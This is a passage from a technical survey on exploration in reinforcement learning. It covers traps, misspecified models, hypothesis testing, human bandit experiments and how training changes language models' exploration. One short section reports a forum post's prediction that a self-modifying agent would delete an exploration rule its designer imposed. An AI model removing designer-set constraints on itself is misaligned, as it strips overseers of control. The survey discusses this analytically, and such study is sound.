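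Opponents of forced exploration want a far-sighted agent with a better prior instead. Suppose two theories of physics both fit everything observed so far, and an experiment would distinguish them but would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether the agent should run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, but a minimum rate of exploration does not depend on that probability. A bad prior can also make an agent explore too much, which a minimum rate would not prevent.

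The two sides disagree because an agent and its designer can value the same test differently. Under the dogmatic hypothesis D, the first use of the new action ends all rewards, so an agent that gives D a probability of 90% refuses the test. Its designer might give D a probability of only 1%, keeping G and B in the same proportions. If one trial is enough to reveal whether G or B is true, the designer values the test at 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action. The designer then has good reason to force the test, even though the agent has good reason to avoid it.

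Forcing an agent to test a hypothesis makes sense only if the designer's beliefs are better than the agent's, and in that case the designer could try to give the agent those beliefs. In principle, this favours the opponents of forced exploration. Its supporters can reply that an exploration rate is easy to set, while nobody knows how to write down a prior that excludes every unreasonable dogma.

A low exploration rate doesn't solve the problem of traps. If the agent tries the new action with 1% probability each round, it has a 63% chance of trying it within 100 rounds. At 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 1,000 rounds. If the rate falls quickly enough, the agent might never try the action, but then a false belief in D might also last forever. In this example, the chance that the agent survives if D is true equals the chance that it never corrects its mistake if D is false.

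A compromise is to confine forced exploration to an early training period, in which an operator takes over the agent's controls and makes it try many things. This removes dogmas about actions the operator is willing to take, but not a belief that something wonderful would happen if the sun exploded. The agent might act on such a belief years later, so the operator still needs to give the agent a prior that assigns the belief little weight.

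### The case against exploration steps

The forum post *Musings on Exploration* gives a fuller version of the second side's argument. It argues against the exploration step, a rule that occasionally makes an agent take an action it doesn't think best. The post claims that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe in a world with traps, because the agent would eventually try actions such as launching a nuclear arsenal or replacing its own program with random data.

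The post also predicts that an agent able to modify itself would remove any such rule. By AIXI's own beliefs, its policy has a higher expected utility than the same policy with exploration added. A commenter replies that an agent would keep the rule if the rule was useful and the agent could recognise this. That is possible for an agent that doubts its own prior or cannot calculate the value of information properly. But an ideal far-sighted agent has already taken into account everything it could expect to learn, so by its own beliefs the rule can only lower its expected utility or leave it unchanged.

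The post concedes that AIXI can get stuck on a dogmatic prior, and suggests that a young agent should defer to a human when it suspects a trap. Later, the agent can look for indirect evidence. For example, small tests and calculations can show that a full nuclear arsenal is dangerous, and a physicist who fears that a huge particle accelerator might destroy the universe can look for signs of the same physics at lower energies. A suspected trap that isn't real would worry the agent only if taking the feared action were the only way to find that out.

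A simplicity prior should make such hypotheses improbable, because each one needs an extra law that applies to a single action. If describing the law takes 20 bits, the hypothesis is about a million times less probable than the same hypothesis without the law. This is a good answer for a reasonable prior, but it doesn't help with a dogmatic one, whose universal machine gives the extra law a very short description.

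The commenter who discusses traps at greatest length also argues that a simple hypothesis might predict well until some critical moment and then turn out to be false in a way that misleads the agent. The agent could not foresee this from past evidence, because the hypothesis had been right every time. The commenter thinks an agent should delegate its choice at exactly those moments.

Troll Bridge is a decision problem that punishes exploration. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge, 1 for crossing safely, and 0 if a troll blows up the bridge, which happens only when the agent crosses as an exploration step. An agent that initially thinks the bridge is dangerous crosses only when it explores, so it sees an explosion every time and concludes that crossing is worth 0. It never learns that it could cross safely if its reason for crossing were that it thought crossing was best.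 *Musings on Exploration* opposes exploration steps but calls this an unfair argument against them, since a troll could just as well punish crossings motivated by an uncertainty bonus or a high value of information. Randomised experiments would fail in such a world too. The post at first exempts Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step. After a commenter points out that Thompson sampling still chooses at random, the post's author accepts that a troll could attack whenever crossing isn't the action with the highest expected utility.

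### Whether a world contains a trap

The same commenter argues that whether a world contains a trap depends partly on how the agent divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions. Action A gives a 70% chance of heaven and a 30% chance of hell. Action B gives a 50% chance of each. If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, A has an expected utility of 0.7 and B has 0.5, so the agent should take A.

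If the agent treats this as one hypothesis with random results, it already knows everything about its environment. A is then the best policy and has no regret, even when it leads to hell. But the agent could describe the same uncertainty with four deterministic hypotheses. The table assumes that the results of A and B are independent.

| Probability | A leads to | B leads to | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
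| 0.35 | Heaven | Heaven | Either |
| 0.35 | Heaven | Hell | A |
| 0.15 | Hell | Heaven | B |
| 0.15 | Hell | Hell | Either |

An agent that knew which row was true would reach heaven 85% of the time. The agent that takes A reaches it 70% of the time, so its expected regret is now 0.15. In the third row, A is a trap because it permanently keeps the agent from a heaven it could have reached. No policy does well in both the second and third rows, since the agent has to choose before it sees any evidence.

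The agent's forecasts and its best action are the same under either description. Expected utility depends only on the average of the hypotheses, while regret and asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy under each hypothesis separately. A choice that looks optimal to a physicist who thinks quantum events are truly random might therefore look suicidal to someone who knew a deeper theory that predicted those events.

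This is a good reason not to demand that an agent avoid every trap. The commenter concludes that we can realistically hope to build an agent that is optimal by our own beliefs, but not one that is almost certain to handle every trap. The danger is still real, because an agent that chooses wrongly ends up in hell however it described the choice. Forcing some exploration doesn't help either, because an agent that sometimes took B in order to learn would reach heaven less often and would have no later choice in which to use what it learned.

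### What traps do to practical shortcuts

If expected utility is the right standard, the remaining difficulty is computing it. According to *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, a standard based on regret is problematic when traps are possible, but maximising expected utility remains well defined. A form of Thompson sampling can approximate the far-sighted agent in reasonable time if there are no traps. Even a loose approximation appears to be much harder when traps are possible, because the usual shortcuts assume the agent can recover from its mistakes.

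The example with D shows how badly a shortcut can fail. A Thompson sampler that gives D a probability of 90% and G a probability of 3% takes the new action whenever it draws G. Until then it takes the familiar action, whose results leave its beliefs unchanged. It has a 95% chance of taking the new action within 100 draws, even though its own beliefs imply that doing so will probably end all its rewards. An optimistic agent does worse, because it acts on G immediately. One possible rule is to be optimistic when a mistake would be minor and reversible, and pessimistic otherwise. To follow it, an agent needs a model good enough to tell the two cases apart.

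## When every hypothesis is wrong: testing the model itself

The guarantees for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Often none of them is, which statisticians call misspecification. For example, a seller who assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises gives probability zero to every curved demand function, and real demand is seldom perfectly straight. The agent can still apply Bayes' rule, but it cannot learn from its posterior that all its hypotheses are wrong.

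### Why posterior probabilities cannot expose a false list

Suppose that the new action in the two-action example succeeds half the time, but the agent considers only G, with a success rate of 0.9, and B, with a success rate of 0.1. The agent tries the action 100 times and sees 50 successes. This result is equally likely under G and B, so the agent's probability for G is still 0.3.

Yet both hypotheses fit the data badly. The agent should have seen about 90 successes if G were true and about 10 if B were true. Each hypothesis gives exactly 50 successes a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, whereas a success rate of 0.5 gives it a probability of about 8%. Bayes' rule discards the information that both fit badly when it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, because it compares the two hypotheses, which fit equally badly, only with each other.

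The belief seldom stays near 0.3. After 100 trials, the numbers of successes and failures differ by about eight on average, and a difference of eight changes the odds by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. An agent that kept trying the action would switch forever between being almost certain of G and almost certain of B.

If the true success rate is 0.6, successes increasingly outnumber failures, and an agent that keeps trying becomes almost certain of G. Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966, and Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) cite it in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*. When the results come from a fixed process, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.31 for G and 0.75 for B.

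G is false, but it leads to the right choice, because 0.6 is more than the familiar action's 0.5. If the familiar action's success rate were 0.7, an agent acting on the same belief would get 0.1 less per round on average. It would keep expecting 0.9 and getting 0.6, because B fits the results even worse.

### Beliefs that settle without being true

The hypothesis that best fits an agent's observations can depend on the agent's own actions. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium for this situation in 2016. An agent is in this equilibrium if its action is the best one given its belief, and if its belief gives weight only to whichever of its hypotheses best fit the results of that action. A Nash equilibrium would require the belief to be correct.

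If the true success rates are 0.6 for the new action and 0.7 for the familiar one, an agent that is certain of G and takes the new action is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An agent that is certain of B and takes the familiar action is also in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The familiar action's results fit both hypotheses equally well.

An agent may also never reach an equilibrium. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack study a seller who can charge a low, middle or high price and is certain that the true demand curve is one of two candidates. The table gives average profits on a scale where the middle price earns zero under both curves.

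| Price | If customers are price-sensitive | If they are not | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

At the high price, the actual profit of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so the seller comes to think that customers are price-sensitive and lowers the price. At the low price, the evidence suggests the opposite, so the seller raises it again. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a seller with only two prices can alternate between them forever.

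The middle price can end the switching because it reveals nothing about which curve is true. A greedy seller charges it whenever both curves have a probability above 1/4. The seller's belief eventually enters this range and then stops changing. A patient seller thinks that learning the right curve would earn it 1 in every later period, so it never charges the middle price and keeps switching. A seller is patient enough to do this if its discount rate per period is below 6/σ², where σ is the size of the random variation in profits. If σ is 10, the threshold is 6%.

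Patience makes this seller worse off. The middle price earns 1 more than either alternative, so the patient seller gives up 1 in every period trying to learn which of two curves is true, when both are false. Patience reduced the risk of settling on the wrong action in the bandit problems above, but there the agent's hypotheses included the true one.

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the patient seller may not notice that its belief is cycling, because every possible record of profits has some chance of occurring under its model, so no record flatly contradicts it. They also suggest reading their analysis as an account of what happens before the seller tests the model and rejects it.

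### Three outcomes for a Thompson sampler

Dai and colleagues work out what happens when a Thompson sampler, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, has only two models, both false, that disagree about the best action. Call the models H and L. The outcome depends on which model fits better under each action:

Δ(a) = KL(truth, L) − KL(truth, H), for the results of action a

A positive Δ means that action a produces evidence for H on average.

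Suppose a seller believes that average sales are either 6 − price (model H) or 4 − price (model L). Revenue is price times sales, so the best price is 3 under H and 2 under L. If sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, Dai and colleagues' formula becomes

Δ(price) = 2 × (actual average sales − the midpoint of the two forecasts)

The midpoint is 2 at a price of 3, and 3 at a price of 2. Three different true demand curves then give three regimes.

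| Actual average sales | Sales at price 3 | Sales at price 2 | Δ(3) | Δ(2) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 − 0.6 × price | 2.2 | 2.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | Self-confirming |
| 6.4 − 1.4 × price | 2.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 | +1.2 | Uniform dominance |
| 7 − 1.8 × price | 1.6 | 3.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Self-defeating |

In the self-confirming regime, each model fits better than the other model at the price that is best under it. A seller who leans towards H charges 3 more often, and the resulting sales strengthen the seller's belief in H. The seller ends up certain of one model, and which one depends on early luck. Average revenue is 6.6 at a price of 3 and 5.6 at a price of 2. If sellers start from even odds, half end up at each price. Those who charge 3 have no regret in the long run, and those who charge 2 lose an average of 1 per round.

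Under uniform dominance, one model fits better at both prices, and the seller becomes certain of it. Dai and colleagues list the average regret as zero, but that is right only if the best action under that model is also the best in reality. In the table, the seller becomes certain of H and charges 3, which brings in 6.6, although a price of 2 would bring in 7.2.

In the self-defeating regime, charging either price produces evidence for the model under which the other price is optimal, so the seller's belief never settles, however much data the seller collects. Here the two prices shift the belief by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the seller charges each half the time. Revenue is 4.8 at a price of 3 and 6.8 at a price of 2, so the average regret is 1 per round.

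In both of the seller's models, sales fall by 1 when the price rises by 1. Dai and colleagues show that a seller who underestimates how sharply sales fall can be in the self-defeating regime, but one who overestimates it cannot. The signs of Δ depend on the models and the truth, so other rules that keep trying both actions face the same three regimes. Endless switching among many models should be rarer. If the models' errors are random and symmetric, the probability that the evidence can balance across all m models is only 1 in 2^(m−1), or 1 in 512 for ten models.

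The self-defeating seller could discover its mistake by comparing its average sales with its models' predictions. After 100 rounds at a price of 3, it would know average sales to within about 0.1. The average would be about 1.6, while its models predicted 3 and 1.

### What a test can detect

A specification test checks whether the results are too improbable under a hypothesis, without comparing that hypothesis with a rival. In the two-action example, an agent could try the new action 20 times, reject G if 14 or fewer tries succeed, and reject B if 6 or more do. If the true success rate is 0.5, the agent has a 96% chance of rejecting both. If G is true, the agent has a 1.1% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

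The chance of such an error grows as the agent repeats the test. If G is true and the agent tests it with every 20 new trials, it has a 68% chance of rejecting G at least once in 100 tests. An agent that has rejected every hypothesis also needs new ones. Bayes' rule cannot provide them, because any hypothesis outside the original set began with a probability of zero.

Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, apply testing to people who play the same game over and over. Each player

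1. holds a hypothesis about how the opponents play
2. uses a strategy that is almost the best reply to it
3. frequently tests the hypothesis against the opponents' recent actions
4. adopts a new hypothesis if the old one fails.

Foster and Young prove that the players are close to equilibrium nearly all the time, meaning no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The players need no prior knowledge of one another's strategies or payoffs, so the result doesn't depend on a prior that includes the truth. *Regret testing* (2006) describes a version in which players choose better actions more often but not always. If the players gradually adjust the procedure's settings, their play converges to the game's Nash equilibria.

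The drawback is that players sometimes reject a correct hypothesis. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, note that these errors lead to rare but recurring periods of experimentation.

### The model that fails least often

Cho and Kasa's agent has several models and suspects that all of them are wrong. Each period, it tests the model it is using. If the model passes, the agent updates the model's parameters and acts as if it will keep the model permanently. If the model fails, the agent picks a model at random, possibly the same one.

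In the long run, the share of time the agent spends on model i is proportional to

πᵢ × exp(Vᵢ ÷ ε)

Here πᵢ is the probability of picking model i after a failure, and ε is the weight the agent gives new data when it updates a model's parameters. Vᵢ measures how hard it is for the model's parameters to drift far enough to fail the test. Suppose two models are equally likely to be picked and have V values of 1 and 2. The agent uses the second model about 7 times as much as the first if ε is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as much if ε is 0.1. As ε approaches zero, the agent almost always uses a single model.

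That model is the most durable, but not necessarily the truest. While the agent uses a model, it adjusts the model's parameters to fit the data its own actions produce, so any of the models can pass the test for a long time. Cho and Kasa therefore regard the rejections as, in a sense, false alarms, and the agent ends up with the model that triggers the fewest false alarms.

They give one example in which this works well. A central bank wants low inflation and low unemployment. In truth, only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, so steady inflation doesn't help. The bank has one model in which higher inflation lowers unemployment, and another in which the two are unrelated and the best inflation target is therefore zero.

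A bank that starts with even odds on the models and averages them by Bayes' rule becomes convinced of the trade-off, and this belief leads to inflation of about 5%. A bank that tests its models switches to the zero target when the trade-off model fails, and in practice never switches back. Cho and Kasa calculate that the zero-target model fails about once in 300,000 periods and the trade-off model about once in 105, although the trade-off model lasted longer than that in simulations.

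This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general. Both of the bank's models are false (even the zero-target model ignores the effect of unexpected inflation), and the Bayesian bank never experiments. Cho and Kasa cite work by Cogley and colleagues in which one of the bank's models is correct and the bank knows every model's parameters. Under those conditions, the Bayesian bank always learns which model is correct.

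In a second example, testing leads the bank to choose the worse of two models. The bank can estimate the trade-off by treating inflation either as something it controls or as a result of demand in the economy. The demand version is further from the truth and leads to higher inflation with no reduction in average unemployment. But its estimates are more precise, so it fails the test less often and the bank ends up using it. This can happen because the test measures how well a model fits and doesn't measure the harm its errors do, which is what the bank cares about.

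### Going back to a wider prior

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) describes an agent that has several possible priors and assigns a probability to each, forming a "prior over priors". At first the agent acts only on the most probable prior and keeps the others in reserve. When information arrives, it checks how probable that information was under the prior it is using.

- If the probability was above a threshold, the agent updates that prior by Bayes' rule.
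- Otherwise, it goes back to the prior over priors, updates that by Bayes' rule, and adopts whichever prior is now the most probable.

Suppose the agent in the two-action example has two priors, a pessimistic one that puts the probability of G at 2% and an optimistic one that puts it at 90%. The agent considers the pessimistic prior 70% likely to be right and the optimistic one 30%, so it starts with the pessimistic one. It then tries the new action twice and succeeds both times. Under the pessimistic prior, the probability of this result was only 2.6%, which is below the agent's threshold of 5%, so the agent reconsiders. Under the optimistic prior, the probability was 73%, and that prior is now 92% likely to be right. The agent switches to it, and its probability for G rises from 2% to 99.9%. If it had kept the pessimistic prior and updated by Bayes' rule, its probability for G would have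 risen to 62%.

Ortoleva proves that an agent behaves this way exactly when its preferences meet a new condition called dynamic coherence and some standard ones, including those for expected utility at each moment. Dynamic coherence rules out circular changes of belief, in which learning A makes the agent sure of B, learning B makes it sure of C, and learning C makes it sure of A, yet its preferences after A and after C differ. The threshold can be zero only if the agent is also dynamically consistent, meaning it never abandons a plan just because it receives information the plan already allowed for. An agent with a threshold of zero follows Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies, and reconsiders only after events it gave zero probability.

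With a higher threshold, the agent loses this consistency. Suppose the familiar action succeeds 80% of the time. Before the two successes, the agent plans to stay with the familiar action even if it sees them, because it expects that the new action would then yield only 0.60 on average. After it sees them, it expects 0.90 from the new action and switches.

The threshold also causes trouble with long records. After five rounds of an action that succeeds half the time, every possible sequence of results has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. An agent that applies a 5% threshold to the whole sequence would reconsider its prior whatever happened. Testing a summary, such as the number of successes, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the summary.

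### Exploring when results are poor

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, combine tests with exploration that depends on how well a player is doing. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies, mostly takes the actions that are best under it, and sometimes tests it on a long run of rounds. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still replace it, with probability

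ξ^f(U)

Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1, U is the player's expected utility, and f is an increasing function that the player can choose. Players with lower expected utility therefore explore more.

In one of Yang and Wu's examples, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and otherwise nothing. Both outcomes where the hunters choose the same animal are equilibria. With f(U) = U and ξ = 0.1, each hunter explores with probability 1 in 1,000 when both hunt hare and 1 in 10,000 when both hunt stag, so they leave the hare equilibrium more readily. Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, players spend almost all their time in the approximate equilibria that are best for the least satisfied player, as measured by f(U).

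A player can exploit this rule by being harder to satisfy. In another example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. If the football fan subtracts 0.1 from its utility when deciding whether to explore, the pair almost always end up at football.

The method is extremely slow. To keep test errors from swamping deliberate exploration, the probability of an error must be below ξ raised to a power greater than the players' total f(U). For the hunters, that means less than 1 in 100 million. By Yang and Wu's formula, a test that must detect errors 0.1 beyond its tolerance then needs more than 7,600 rounds. Two hunters who both hunt hare would play an average of nearly four million rounds before either explored.

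Yang and Wu also assume that the list of possible beliefs is fine-grained enough for some combination of them to pass every player's test. An agent that considered only success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 when the true rate was 0.5 would keep drawing new beliefs forever.

### A break with expected utility or an approximation to it?

Cho and Kasa acknowledge that their agent violates Bayesian principles. A Bayesian agent would put all the models into one prior, average over them, and experiment when that was worthwhile. If it had to pick a single model, it would compare the models' expected losses rather than their statistical fit.

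Breaking these principles can make an agent turn down free evidence because it expects to overreact to it, as Neth's Ann does. Before it sees any results, Ortoleva's agent in the example above gives two successes a probability of 2.6%. Under its pessimistic prior, switching to the new action after seeing them would lose 0.2 in expected reward. If it foresees that it will switch, it should be willing to give up about 0.005 in expected reward to avoid seeing the results.

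Defenders of testing can answer that the pessimistic prior is the wrong standard, because it was only part of what the agent believed. An agent that averaged both priors from the start would give G a probability of 28% at first and 97% after two successes. It would then expect more than 0.8 from the new action, so it would switch too. Ortoleva's agent makes the same choice here as a Bayesian with the wider prior, but it only has to work with one prior until it is surprised. Ortoleva suggests that the effort of considering many models may be one reason people behave this way.

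An agent can also detect that its specific hypotheses are wrong by including a broader one in its list. Suppose the original agent gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a third hypothesis, under which the new action's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After ten successes in 20 trials, this hypothesis has a probability of 88%. Unlike a failed test, it also provides a prediction for the next trial, which has a success probability of 0.5 by Laplace's rule.

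False alarms don't build up in the same way either. If G is true, the odds of the third hypothesis against G stay the same on average, however long the agent continues. Those odds would have to grow about 300-fold for the third hypothesis to reach 50%, so the chance that this ever happens is at most about 1 in 300, whereas the repeated 20-trial test had a 68% chance of wrongly rejecting G.

An agent that can write down such a hypothesis and calculate with it should therefore use the wider list of hypotheses rather than a test. Both steps are easy in a simple bandit problem but may be impossible for an economy, because "something else is true" does not give a probability for any outcome. Cho and Kasa cite Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, who warned that nobody could plan even a picnic by applying that theory in full.

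Testing is most defensible as a substitute, one that takes little computation, for hypotheses that the agent cannot list or compute. How well it substitutes for them depends on what the agent does after its model fails a test. Ortoleva's agent returns to a wider prior, which keeps it fairly close to a Bayesian. Cho and Kasa's agent can end up with the more harmful model because that model fails less often, and no reasonable prior would justify that choice.

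A test is also limited to the results of actions the agent has taken, so an agent that always takes the familiar action will never reject B or the dogmatic hypothesis D, even if G is true. Yang and Wu's players can escape such beliefs only because they sometimes replace a hypothesis that has passed its test.

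## How people and language models explore in experiments

A greedy agent and a far-sighted agent often take the same action, so a single choice seldom reveals which kind of agent made it. In the original two-action example, they choose differently only when three or more rounds remain. Psychologists use this difference to test whether people choose options in order to learn about them. Experiments on language models have mostly measured how well a model scores and how often it stops choosing the best option.

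### One choice left or six

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in 2014. A participant plays many short games, each with two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. The machines' average payoffs differ by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8. The computer chooses the first four plays, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. The participant then gets either one free choice or six, and knows from the start of the game which it will be.

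In many bandit experiments, people prefer machines that pay well and so learn most about those machines, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reward on their choices from the effect of information. The dictated plays avoid this problem by making what participants know about a machine independent of how well it pays. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because at that point participants have the same kind of evidence in short and long games.

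Directed exploration is how much more people prefer the machine they have seen only once when the game is long than when it is short. Random exploration is how much more loosely their choices follow the observed averages in long games than in short ones. A simple measure of random exploration is how often people pick the machine with the lower average after seeing each machine twice.

Wilson and his co-authors had 31 students play 320 games each. With six choices left, the students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its observed average was 8 points lower. In long games, 25 of the 30 students in the analysis valued information more, and 28 chose more randomly. An optimal player would value information somewhat less than the students did and wouldn't choose randomly at all.

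A greedy agent would choose the same way in short and long games, whatever its prior, so the change shows that people give weight to later choices. They may not be calculating what the information is worth, because a rule of thumb such as "try the less familiar machine if there is time" would have a similar effect.

*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) added games in which the machines took points away. Both kinds of exploration increased with the number of choices left, by about as much for losses as for gains. But people also picked the less familiar machine more often in the loss games, even with only one choice left. Information gained from the last choice can't be used, so this preference must have another source.

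Krueger and colleagues use people's priors to explain why they explore more when facing losses than gains. Suppose a participant expects a machine to take 40 points and gives that expectation the same weight as one observation. If two machines have each taken 60 points on average, the participant's estimate is −50 for a machine seen once and −55 for one seen three times, so the less familiar machine looks better. With gains, a prior of 40 and an average of 60 make the less familiar machine look worse. This account predicts that people will favour the less familiar machine more when the average is −60 than when it is −40, and they did. Prospect theory, in which people take risks to avoid losses, predicts the reverse.

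A greedy agent with such a prior would often try unfamiliar options even though it placed no value on learning. Researchers could easily mistake this for exploration if their experiment never varied the number of remaining choices.

In theory, people who care less about the future should explore less. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared behaviour in the Horizon Task with answers to a questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. People who discounted the future more did less directed exploration, but their random exploration was no different. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because much of the correlation came from games with a single free choice, where exploring can't improve later choices. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*,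 magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain also affected only directed exploration, which suggests that the two kinds depend on partly separate processes.

### Whether random choices are really random

A choice that looks random may follow a rule that the psychologist's model leaves out. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for such rules in Horizon Task data from 1,392 people. They reasoned that if people follow a complicated rule in long games, a flexible neural network should learn it and predict choices in long games about as well as in short ones.

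| Model | Correct predictions, one choice left | Correct predictions, six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Neural networks told who was playing (average of seven designs) | 81.9% | 75.9% |

The networks predicted choices in both kinds of game about two percentage points better, but the gap between the two kinds stayed at about six points. The gap was already there in people's first game, so practice doesn't explain it. Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained. An agent with a constant level of noise would not show this pattern, so people seem to choose more randomly when exploring is more useful.

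The networks could use only the recorded data, so they too would treat a choice that followed from a passing thought as random. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people played identical games more than once. Some of the apparent noise in their choices was the same each time, but a substantial part wasn't.

### Fitting exploration rules to people's choices

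Researchers have also asked which known strategy people's choices most resemble. In *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018), Gershman compared upper confidence bounds, which add a bonus for uncertainty, with Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs. The two rules affect a person's choices differently.

Suppose a person's beliefs about options A and B follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and the person expects A to pay V points more than B. The probability that a Thompson sampler takes A is

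Φ(V ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If V is 5 and both standard deviations are 5, the sampler takes A 76% of the time. If both are 10, it takes A 64% of the time. Total uncertainty therefore makes its choices less sensitive to the difference in expected reward.

Choices based on upper confidence bounds depend instead on the difference in uncertainty between the options. With a bonus of one standard deviation, an option with a standard deviation of 10 gets 5 points more than an option with a standard deviation of 5. If we plot how often a person takes A as a function of V, this bonus shifts the curve sideways, while Thompson sampling makes it flatter.

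Gershman found both effects in two experiments, and a hybrid of the two rules fitted the choices best. Its formula is

P(A) = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × (σ_A − σ_B) + w₃ × V ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe how strongly each influence affects the person. The good fit doesn't mean that people compute standard deviations. As with any finite list of hypotheses, the winner is only the best of the rules in the comparison, and a different rule might fit better still.

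### When people avoid uncertain options

Other experiments have found no preference for uncertain options, or even an aversion to them. In 2012, Élise Payzan-LeNestour and Peter Bossaerts suggested that people have two conflicting motives, because an unknown option may offer a new opportunity but may also be dangerous. If so, tasks could produce opposite results depending on which motive they arouse more.

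In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy studied exploration without danger. Participants learned about four tables, each with two decks of blue and orange cards. In each round, they chose one of two tables and turned over a card from it. Participants earned nothing from the cards at this stage. After an unpredictable number of rounds, a test rewarded them for knowing which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour.

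People usually chose the table they knew less about, but when they were very uncertain about both, they tended to choose the better-known one. This reduced the information they collected but did not noticeably harm their learning. One proposed explanation is that choosing the better-known table saves mental effort. That is compatible with Good's theorem, which covers only free evidence, because evidence that takes effort to absorb isn't free.

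The experiment shows what people do when their only goal is to learn, so it cannot measure how much reward they would give up for information.

### How training changes a language model's exploration

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 usually explored too little in simple bandit problems. GPT-4 did well when the prompt summarised past results and asked it to reason step by step. In 2025, Schmied and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 models also played greedily, and that training them on the rewards made them explore more.

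In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what training changes. Two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, played bandit problems with five actions and noisy rewards. The models saw a summary of each action's average reward and number of trials. Games lasted 50 rounds in training and 300 in testing.

The team compared four kinds of training. The first rewarded a model with the bandit's own rewards, and the second with a less noisy score based on each action's true average reward. The third rewarded it for choosing the same action as an upper-confidence rule. The fourth trained it on worked examples of that rule's calculations. The table gives results for the 7B model and three standard strategies over 64 test games. The last column shows the share of games in which the agent never took the best action from round 150 onwards.

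| Agent | Average reward | Greedy choices | Best action abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0% |
| Upper confidence bounds | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on true averages | 1.01 | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching the upper-confidence rule | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |
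| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |

Before training, Qwen never abandoned the best action, but it took the action with the best record in only 65% of rounds. Here it exploited too little, unlike the models in the earlier studies. Training raised its average reward by at least a quarter and made it greedier. The highest abandonment rate for a trained model, 9.4%, is only six games, compared with three for the upper-confidence rule and 16 for the greedy one. The rise from zero to six is some evidence that training increased the risk of abandoning the best action, but a difference of three games is very little evidence that the trained model is worse than the upper-confidence rule it learned from.

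The model's written reasoning suggests why the student became greedier. The upper-confidence rule it was supposed to copy gives each action a score of

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln t ÷ N)

where t is the round number and N is how many times the agent has taken the action. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model described a variant in which ln t became ln(N + 1). In the original rule, an action's bonus grows while the agent ignores it. In the variant it stays the same, so an action tried once keeps a bonus of about 0.42. If the single result was 0.5 below the leading action's average, the model has no reason to try the action again unless the leader gets worse. This is the hot stove effect, written into a formula.

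Rewarding the model for matching the teacher did little to correct this. The teacher, an upper-confidence rule, made greedy choices in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so the model could earn most of its reward by being greedy too.

Counts of abandoned actions can be misleading. The teacher's exploration bonus is only about a third as large as the bonus in UCB1. If an action's first result is 1.5 below the leading action's average, the teacher won't try it again for about 8,000 rounds, which looks the same as permanent abandonment in a 300-round test. A far-sighted agent also permanently abandons a good action when it expects too little from another trial. Over 50 rounds, the length of the training games, the greedy strategy earned as much on average as the upper-confidence rule. Chen and colleagues therefore show that training on average reward can produce agents that stop exploring early, but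 they don't show that stopping early was a mistake over those 50 rounds.

The example prompt in the paper also doesn't include the number of rounds left, so a model given this prompt can't adjust its exploration to how many remain, as participants in the Horizon Task can.

### When an action's name acts as a prior

Standard bandit strategies don't use the names of actions, but a language model reads them and may draw conclusions from them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model chose among three actions with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best.

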